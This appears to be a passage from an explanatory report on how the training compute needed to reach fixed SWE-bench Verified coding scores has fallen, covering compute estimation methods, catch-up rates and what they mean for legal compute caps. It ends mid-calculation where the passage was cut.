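# Falling training compute needed to reach fixed scores on autonomous coding benchmarks

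## Coding benchmarks, training compute and compute caps

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of automatically graded programming problems that AI developers use to compare models. One prominent benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a model can work through a software problem on its own. The largest models from a few companies have tended to set its record scores. Smaller models, whose parameters anyone can download, have later matched some of those scores with far less training compute. This decline in required compute matters to AI law because several legal regimes classify models by training compute, and some proposals would ban training runs above a certain size. Such a cap prevents developers from training a model with a given ability only as long as that ability requires more compute than the cap allows.

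### From bug report to score

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark from pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, of which the best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent.

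Some of those tasks were close to impossible, for instance because passing a test required the exact wording of a warning that wasn't in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a cleaned-up version, for which 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. The screening removed 68.3 percent of the tasks reviewed, and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the rest.

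One of the 500 concerns Django, a framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported a fault in the two pieces of code that check new usernames. Both compared the name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python the closing `$` also allows a line break at the end, so Django accepted usernames that ended with this invisible character. In the same report, Grosse proposed fixing the fault by beginning the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z`.

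A model under test gets the text of this report and a copy of Django from before the repair, but not the tests. It has to find the right file among thousands, change the pattern in both places, try out the result and submit a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

The grader takes the old version of Django, adds the tests that came with the human fix, applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the model's patch fixes the fault. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the human fix, so they show whether the patch breaks anything else. According to Jimenez and colleagues, a typical task in the original set has one test in the first group and 51 in the second. A patch that fails any of these tests gets no credit.

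Django's developers chose a slightly different repair from Grosse's. They changed the ending to `\Z` but kept the opening `^`, having confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave the same way in this setting. A model that followed Grosse exactly should still pass, because the grader runs the code and doesn't compare the model's patch with the human one. But the human patch is public, so a model could look it up. *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research institute Epoch AI documents its own runs of the benchmark, says its staff guard against this by cutting off network access and deleting the project history that comes after the issue.

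For the SWE-bench family, "score" means the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks that a system solves in this all-or-nothing sense. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points, and a score of 70 percent means 350 solved tasks. Most of the tasks are small repairs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators expected an experienced engineer to need under 15 minutes for 39 percent of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52 percent. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed", and systems with equal scores on it may differ in ability.

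A score also depends on the scaffold as well as the model. A language model only produces text, so to repair Django it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies instructions, tools such as a command line and a file editor, and a loop in which the model acts, sees the outcome and acts again. Some scaffolds also produce several candidate patches and choose among them. When Brand and Denain ran R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with their own tools, it resolved 33 percent of the tasks. DeepSeek had reported 57.6 percent for the same model with a scaffold named Agentless. Anyone who compares an early model in a crude scaffold with a later one in a good scaffold will therefore mistake some of the scaffold's effect for a reduction in the training compute needed. The SWE-bench website keeps a separate "Bash Only" comparison for readers who want to compare the language models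 themselves.

### How developers make a model, and what training compute counts

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. In base training, or pre-training, the developer adjusts the parameters by having the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text and code. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts, such as patches that pass their tests.

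The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can run it or train it further, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access. Many recent models of both kinds are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any given token. A model with 30 billion parameters might have 3 billion active ones, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

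Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In the broad sense, it covers any training on text that another model has written. According to a post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the second model, but it depends on someone having already trained the first.

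Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would need roughly 4,100 of these chips for 13 weeks, and more chips in practice, because chips do not sustain their rated speed during training.

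People disagree about which operations to count toward total training compute. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only base training, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute, and 14 percent in the second-largest case they knew of. Under the EU AI Act, the total also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Fine-tuning's small share has become a weaker reason to exclude it since 2024, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length. Epoch AI points out that developers also publish too little about how much compute this uses to fit a reliable trend.

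Open weights also make training compute harder to count. A team that downloads a finished model and trains it on coding tasks may use very little compute after the download, which is its added compute. Cumulative compute also includes what the original developer used to train the base model, but not the training of any other model whose outputs the team used. A coding agent can have low added compute and high cumulative compute, so a law would have to specify which one it limits.

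Neither measure includes the compute used to run the model after training, which can be considerable for coding agents. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) reports that a single attempt at a task routinely takes hundreds of thousands of tokens. A developer can raise a model's score with longer or repeated attempts, without increasing training compute.

### Thresholds and caps

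Regulators use training compute mainly for practical reasons. A model's potential harm is hard to measure even once the model exists, but a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it begins from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Large runs also need thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide and often belong to a cloud company that can confirm how much computation a customer bought without learning what the customer did with it. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a rule that applies only to large runs spares small developers. Compute also loosely tracks ability, since more training compute generally produces a more capable model when the method stays the same.

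They use these grounds to defend a threshold that triggers duties. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the authorities, test the model and report on its risks, and the test results then help determine what else the developer must do. The EU AI Act contains such a threshold, as did the 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked. Heim and Koessler call this kind of threshold an "initial filter" and argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

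A compute cap is a legal limit that forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. When a model trained below the limit turns out to have a dangerous ability, a cap can fail more seriously than a notification threshold. Under a threshold, the regulator isn't notified of the model but may still learn of it through tests of its abilities or a count of its users. A cap with no other rules relies on training compute alone, so the developer has broken no law and the only safeguard has failed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the regulation of AI systems in use, finds growing agreement among researchers that training-compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but not enough to regulate AI on their own.

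Heim and Koessler knew that better methods reduce the compute an ability requires. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Sara Hooker, whose critique they answer, had warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. The two positions differ largely on how fast the link will weaken, which researchers can try to measure.

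### The catch-up rate

The measure is the catch-up rate: the factor by which the least training compute known to reach a fixed score falls in a year. If C1 is the least compute known at an earlier date, C2 the least known at a later date, and t the number of years between them, then

r = (C1/C2)^(1/t)

In a hypothetical example, the smallest training run known in January to produce a score of 60 percent used 10^25 FLOP. In July, another developer reaches 60 percent with 10^24 FLOP. The requirement has fallen tenfold in half a year, so C1/C2 is 10, t is 0.5, and r = 10^(1/0.5) = 100. The catch-up rate of 100 times a year extrapolates the tenfold fall observed over six months to a full year.

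A halving time is often easier to picture. In months it is 12 × ln 2 / ln r, which for r = 100 gives 12 × 0.693 / 4.605, or about 1.8. The same formula converts other rates:

| Catch-up rate, times per year | Halving time | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| 30 | 2.4 months | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 1.8 months | 1 year |

Because of the exponent 1/t, errors in compute estimates distort the annual rate more when the runs are close together. If the January run in the example really used a third of the estimated compute, the fall is 3.3-fold instead of tenfold, and the rate drops from 100-fold to about 11-fold a year. Had the same two runs been two years apart, the same error would have lowered the rate only from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Outsiders often have to guess the compute used to train closed models, so errors of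 this size are quite possible.

The starting compute figure can mislead even when it is exact. The first developer to reach a score may have used far more compute than the task needed, either from haste or because the model was meant for many things besides coding. A more careful rival can then lower the record within weeks, and the formula will show rapid progress even though much of the fall came from removing waste. The end point, C2, is the least compute *known* to suffice. Someone may have managed with less and not disclosed it, in which case the formula would understate progress.

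Catch-up differs from frontier progress, which is how much better the best models become for the same compute. Epoch AI explains the link with a line that plots ability against training compute. A better method moves the line, so a developer can reach the old ability with less compute or a higher ability with the same compute. If the new line ran parallel to the old one, a single number would describe the saving at every scale. The two kinds of progress will probably differ in size, partly because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from and so mostly helps developers who are behind. Some methods also save more in large runs than in small ones, which changes the line's slope. Frontier progress is also harder to observe, because it requires a guess at what the old methods would have achieved in a run that nobody carried out.

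For a compute cap, catch-up is the more direct concern. Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody has yet reached a particular coding score with less than 10^25 FLOP. When the law takes effect, the score requires ten times the legal limit. The limit stays fixed while developers keep improving their data and methods. If the score needs less compute each year, a legal run could reach it once the compute needed has fallen tenfold. The time this takes depends on the rate of decline.

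## Estimating the training compute of closed and open models

Calculating a catch-up rate requires the training compute of at least two models, which developers seldom publish. Researchers usually estimate it either from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Many developers of open-weight models publish the size and the amount of text. Developers of closed models mostly publish none of these details, so outsiders have to work from test scores, remarks about cost and reports about data centres.

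### Parameters and tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the institute's database of AI models, explains the first method. When a model processes a token, each parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. During training, the software then works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

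training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Text that the developer uses twice counts twice.

Two models from Qwen3, a family that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, show how the formula works. Tramel, who keeps a table of open-weight models with their developers' statements about data, quotes Alibaba's figure of 36 trillion tokens for every Qwen3 model. Qwen3-32B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token:

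6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The two models are almost the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, but training the second took a little under a tenth of the compute. This is because the software skips the experts that a token doesn't use, in both the forward and the backward pass. Total size is therefore a poor guide to training compute. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token, and its training compute comes to about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than that of the dense model with 32 billion parameters.

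The formula is approximate because it ignores part of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others. This compute grows with the length of the text. But the formula works well enough when its inputs are public. For Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model that Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI lists.

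### Chips and time

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it sustains. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs, because chips sometimes wait for memory or the network. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Training one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. The V100 is rated at 125 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, the run comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

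A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, since chips work faster with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip in its usual 16-bit format and 1,513 trillion in an 8-bit format. Guessing the wrong format alone therefore puts the estimate off by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from parameter and token counts where it can, mainly because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

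For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, nearly every input is a guess. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800. The lowest inputs give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation, and the highest give about 7 × 10^26 at 50 percent. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so this eightfold range is somewhat too wide. Even so, Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, which is below the range.

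### The closed models that set coding records

That list has entries up to about mid-2025 and covers most of the closed models that first reached notable coding scores. The table below gives Epoch AI's figures and precision labels, and adds GPT-5 from a later article.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
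| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Low-precision | Benchmark scores, with a remark about cost as support |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26) | Low-precision | Remarks about cost |
| o1 | No figure; probably above 10^25 | Speculative | Its likely base model and OpenAI's resources |
| GPT-5 | No figure; probably below GPT-4.5 | None | Argument about how OpenAI divided its compute |

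Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its database by confidence. It expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of the estimate 90 percent of the time for "Confident" estimates, a factor of 10 for "Likely" ones and a factor of about 31 for "Speculative" ones. The database's guide classes the GPT-4 estimate as "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

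Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using models with known training compute, it fitted a curve relating compute to score for each of several benchmarks. It then found the compute that matched GPT-4o's score on each curve and took the median. To check the method, it left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

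This method estimates compute from benchmark scores, so using its estimates to measure a catch-up rate is circular, which is a more serious problem than the method's average error. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute. The estimates are also probably too high. They assume that a developer needed as much compute to reach a score as the comparison models did, but a developer with better methods would have needed less. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by comparing only with models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but it thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably more efficient than Llama 3. If so, their true compute was lower than the table says, and any fall measured from those figures is too large.

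For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least, training cost provides a second source of evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the model cost "a few $10M's" to train. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. If "a few" means $30 million, and an H100 cost $2 an hour and ran at 40 percent utilisation, the result is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With $20 million, $3 an hour and 30 percent, it drops to 7 × 10^24. With $50 million, $1.50 an hour and 50 percent, it rises to 6 × 10^25. The score-based figure is in the upper part of this range.

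The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is similar. According to a note that Willison reposted, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute has an uncertainty of roughly a factor of three in each direction. The table lists slightly less compute for it than for its predecessor, but the difference is too small relative to this uncertainty to show which model used more.

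Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which raises its scores without further training, so Epoch AI declined to infer its training compute from those scores. It argued only that OpenAI had probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. In the spending study, Epoch AI assumed that training the o-series had added 1 to 30 percent to the base models' compute. The same study used 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, and the point estimate in the table is toward the top of that range as well.

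GPT-5's training compute has been estimated only relative to GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because this improved results more cheaply and competitors left it little time. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its base training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-4.5's compute gives an upper limit for GPT-5's, but an imprecise one, because estimates for GPT-4.5 differ so widely.

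There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. The head of Nvidia said that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), but he didn't say how long the run lasted. A five-month run would use five times as much compute as a one-month run on the same chips. OpenAI has also published the log-perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict text they haven't seen. That figure depends on the data and methods as well as the compute, so it can't simply be converted into FLOP. It also covers only base training, which thezvi says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* misses "at least half the picture".

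### What the developers of open models leave out

Open weights reveal how many parameters a model has, but not how much text its developer used. Several large Chinese developers publish that number. In Tramel's table, Mistral, xAI and Cohere are among those that have not done so for their listed models. Applying the formula to some of the disclosed figures gives the following estimates for base training:

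| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Base training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano (Nvidia) | 3.5 billion | 25 trillion | 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu, or Z.ai) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu, or Z.ai) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

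This method is harder to apply to Alibaba's later models. Alibaba said it used considerably more data for the first Qwen3.5 model than for Qwen3, but The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight model race is far from* gives no token count. A sensible lower bound is the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3. The first Qwen3.5 model has 17 billion active parameters, so on this assumption its base training took at least 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If Alibaba used twice as many tokens, the figure would be 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

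The assumption is weaker for the smaller Qwen3.5 models. Alibaba used the same amount of text for every size of Qwen3, but Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens and the smallest on 2 trillion. For Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, the lower bound also requires that Alibaba did not go back to a smaller dataset.

The other gap in these estimates is reinforcement learning, because developers rarely disclose how much compute it takes. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used roughly a hundred times as much compute for base training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI, so leaving out post-training added little error. Developers have since expanded post-training quickly, and Epoch AI cites one estimate that its compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would catch up with base training in eight months if base training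 stayed the same size, though Epoch AI doubted that the growth could last much more than a year. Alibaba credits much of Qwen3.5's improvement to a greatly expanded phase of reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder.

Reinforcement learning takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate each token of an attempt and another 6 to train on it, or 8 in all. For a model with 36 trillion tokens of base training, reinforcement learning would use a tenth as much compute as base training after 2.7 trillion tokens of attempts. A coding agent can use 300,000 tokens on one attempt, so this would take about nine million attempts. A company with automatically graded coding tasks could conceivably produce that many.

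The hardware method doesn't help much here, because utilisation drops when a model spends most of its time generating text. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for base training on H800 chips. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

### What to include in the count

Even with perfect records, two people could give different compute figures for the same model, depending on whether they count the training of the base model it started from. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by training the already public base version of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so the added training took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the original 15.5 trillion tokens brings the total to about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

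Epoch AI's database includes the base model's compute in a model's training compute and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it, are therefore a single entry. This avoids counting the same base training many times, but a post-trained version with much better coding ability isn't counted separately.

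Cumulative compute, as defined earlier, leaves out the training of other models whose outputs the developer used, which can be a large omission. Nvidia used Qwen3-30B-A3B to rewrite web pages into about 2.1 trillion tokens of training text for Nemotron-3 Nano. Generating those tokens took only about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2 percent of Nemotron's base training, plus the compute for processing the original pages. But Alibaba had used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 5.3 × 10^23 for Nemotron's base training. Including Qwen3-30B-A3B's training would more than double Nemotron's total.

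Whether to include it depends on the purpose. A developer who downloads an existing model doesn't have to repeat its training, and a cap on single training runs wouldn't count that compute either. Someone estimating how much compute a whole society needs to reach an ability from scratch should include it, divided among all the models that relied on the existing one. Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had played a part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If he is right, the figure for that model needs no such addition.

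All these counts also leave out failed runs and experiments. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on the final training runs of released models with their total spending on compute for research and development. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open models, over roughly the following year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and drops to 12.2 percent without them. For Anthropic there is only a broader estimate, which does not separate final runs from other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026.

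These are shares of spending, and experiments probably produce fewer operations per dollar than final runs, since chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs. Leaving out experiments doesn't change a catch-up rate if the leader and the follower have the same share. If the leader has OpenAI's share and the follower has MiniMax's, counting all research spending would make the measured fall about 2.4 times larger. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower might need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leader which ideas work. MiniMax's figure fits this explanation but Z.ai's doesn't, so they treat the evidence as inconclusive.

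### How estimation errors change the yearly rate

A threefold error in one estimate changes the catch-up rate by a factor of 9 when the two models are six months apart, 3 when they are a year apart and 1.7 when they are two years apart.

The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet corresponds to such an error. As an illustration, if a model with the base training compute of Qwen3-30B-A3B matched one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores, the compute needed to reach that score would have fallen 52-fold on the central estimate. The table gives the resulting yearly rate for three possible intervals between the two models.

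| Time between the models | Claude used a third of the estimate | Estimate correct | Claude used three times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 310 | 2,800 | 25,000 |
| 12 months | 17 | 52 | 160 |
| 24 months | 4.2 | 7.2 | 13 |

The six-month row is almost useless, but the two-year row is still precise enough to distinguish a fast decline from a slow one. Errors in the second model's compute add further uncertainty. If each estimate has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, and the errors are independent, the ratio between the estimates has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of about 4.7. Errors that change both estimates by the same factor cancel out. For example, omitting reinforcement learning from both estimates doesn't affect the ratio if it added the same percentage to each model's compute.

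Other errors bias the measured rate of decline in a particular direction. Missing tokens and undisclosed reinforcement learning make the compute estimate for an open model too low, and estimates from test scores are probably too high for the older closed models, so both make the measured decline too large. Undisclosed reinforcement learning in a closed model makes the decline look too small, because the model used more compute than estimated. These biases are hard to correct with what developers publish. For two models released less than a year apart, it's safer to report the fall in compute and the two release dates than to calculate a yearly rate.

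## When open models matched frontier coding scores, and with how much compute

Small open models have matched closed models' scores of 33 to 77 percent on SWE-bench Verified about seven to eleven months after the closed models came out. The dates of these matches are fairly certain, but the compute figures are not. By the available estimates, the open models needed 9 to 77 times less training compute than the closed models they matched.

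Each date is the month the developer released the model, and each score is the developer's own figure for one attempt per task, unless another tester is named. An open model counts as small if it has at most 80 billion parameters in total. A model matches a score if it comes within half a percentage point, which is two or three tasks. Developers release so many open-weight models that a little-known one may have reached a given score sooner, so the lags are upper limits.

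### The closed models' scores

When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, it reported that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent with the best of several open-source scaffolds it had tried. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.4 percent, according to Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, and an update in October 2024 raised this to 49.0 percent, above the previous best of 45 percent. Anthropic got that result with a simple scaffold that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

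Towards AI reports a score of 62.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, while Papernotes reports 63.7 percent on a subset of 489 tasks. These are probably the same result, since 63.7 percent of 489 is about 311 tasks, or 62.3 percent of the full 500 if the 11 missing tasks count as failures. Anthropic also reported 70.3 percent for a setup that ranked parallel attempts, which breaks the rule of one attempt per task.

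It is less clear which model first reached 72 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, 2025. Opus 4 scored 72.5 percent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 4 Family and Claude Code* (2025), and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7 percent, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, Towards AI was already citing a reported 71.7 percent for OpenAI's o3. Counting o3 as the first adds at least three months to the lag. Epoch AI has no compute figure for o3, so a rate can be calculated only from the Claude models.

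Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Sonnet 4 at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and that of Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It labels both estimates "Speculative", its least certain grade. It reasons that Anthropic may have scaled Sonnet 4 up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly used more compute than 3.5 Sonnet.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported a score of 77.2 percent, averaged over ten trials. Anthropic suggested in the prompt that the model use its tools more than a hundred times per task. The score was 82.0 percent when Sonnet 4.5 made several attempts in parallel and a model chose among the resulting patches. Epoch AI's list has no compute estimate for Sonnet 4.5.

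### The open models that matched them

| Level | Closed model | Its compute, FLOP | Small open match | Its compute, FLOP | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4o, May 2024, 33.2% | 3.8 × 10^25 | Fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B, spring 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | About 11 months |
| 49% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated), October 2024, 49.0% | 3.6 × 10^25 | Devstral Small 1.1 (24 billion parameters), July 2025, 53.6% | Token count undisclosed | 9 months |
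| 62% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025, 62.3% | 3.4 × 10^25 | Devstral Small 2 (24 billion), December 2025, 68.0% | Token count undisclosed | 10 months |
| 72% | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025, 72.7% | 5.0 × 10^25 | Qwen3.5-27B, February 2026, 72.4% | 5.8 × 10^24 or more | 9 months |
| 77% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025, 77.2% | No estimate | Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026, 77.2% | 5.8 × 10^24 or more | 7 months |

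By spring 2025, several fine-tunes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had passed 33 percent, some of them from small academic training runs. Epoch AI's figure of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the 72-billion-parameter version implies about 18 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter version on the same text, its base training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024, only four months after GPT-4o, and the rest of the lag was the time others took to turn it into a good coding agent.

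Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, scored 46.8 percent when it came out in May 2025, just short of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An update in July raised its score to 53.6 percent. Mistral hasn't disclosed its token counts, so any compute figure for Devstral is a guess. Training would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, or between 1.4 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a dataset of 10 to 30 trillion tokens. If the same range holds for Devstral Small 2, that model used 8 to 24 times less compute than the central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

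OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet much sooner. It came out in August 2025, less than six months after the Claude model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified (generic score)*, a page that collects published results, lists it at 60.7 percent, eight tasks short of Claude's 62.3 percent. However, the score might not hold up with another scaffold. Vals AI ran most models on its leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line. The larger gpt-oss-120b resolved just 33.6 percent of the tasks there. Wizwand also lists GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 31 billion parameters, at 59.2 percent, below what gpt-oss-20b had reached months earlier.

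Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Alibaba released in February 2026, is more useful as evidence of how much compute open models needed to match frontier scores than of when they did so. It uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives scores between 70.6 and 71.3 percent with three different scaffolds, which is above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level but a little below Claude Sonnet 4's.

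Alibaba made the model by training an existing base, Qwen3-Next, on what the technical report describes only as "trillions of tokens" of code and related text, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Estimating its cumulative compute therefore requires guessing how many tokens were used for the base and for the later training. If the base used between half and all of the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, and the later training used 2 to 9 trillion, the total would be 20 to 45 trillion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^23 to 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A middle value of 30 trillion tokens gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures exclude the reinforcement learning and the training of several specialist models that Alibaba distilled into the final one.

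The dates of the three later matches are better documented because Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models, publishes a release log. Qwen3.5-27B came out on February 24, 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on April 16, and Qwen3.6-27B on April 22. Wizwand lists Qwen3.5-27B at 72.4 percent, one or two tasks below Claude Sonnet 4. Alibaba reports 73.4 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters.

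Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports a score of 77.2 percent, equal to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Alibaba and Anthropic used similar setups, giving their models a command line, a file editor and about 200,000 tokens, though Anthropic counted only the model's reasoning toward that limit. When Vals AI ran both models in the same scaffold, they tied again at 70.0 percent, about seven points lower.

### Yearly rates measured from closed models

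Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder-Next make a good worked example. The closed model's estimated compute is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the open model's is 5.4 × 10^23, so the fall is

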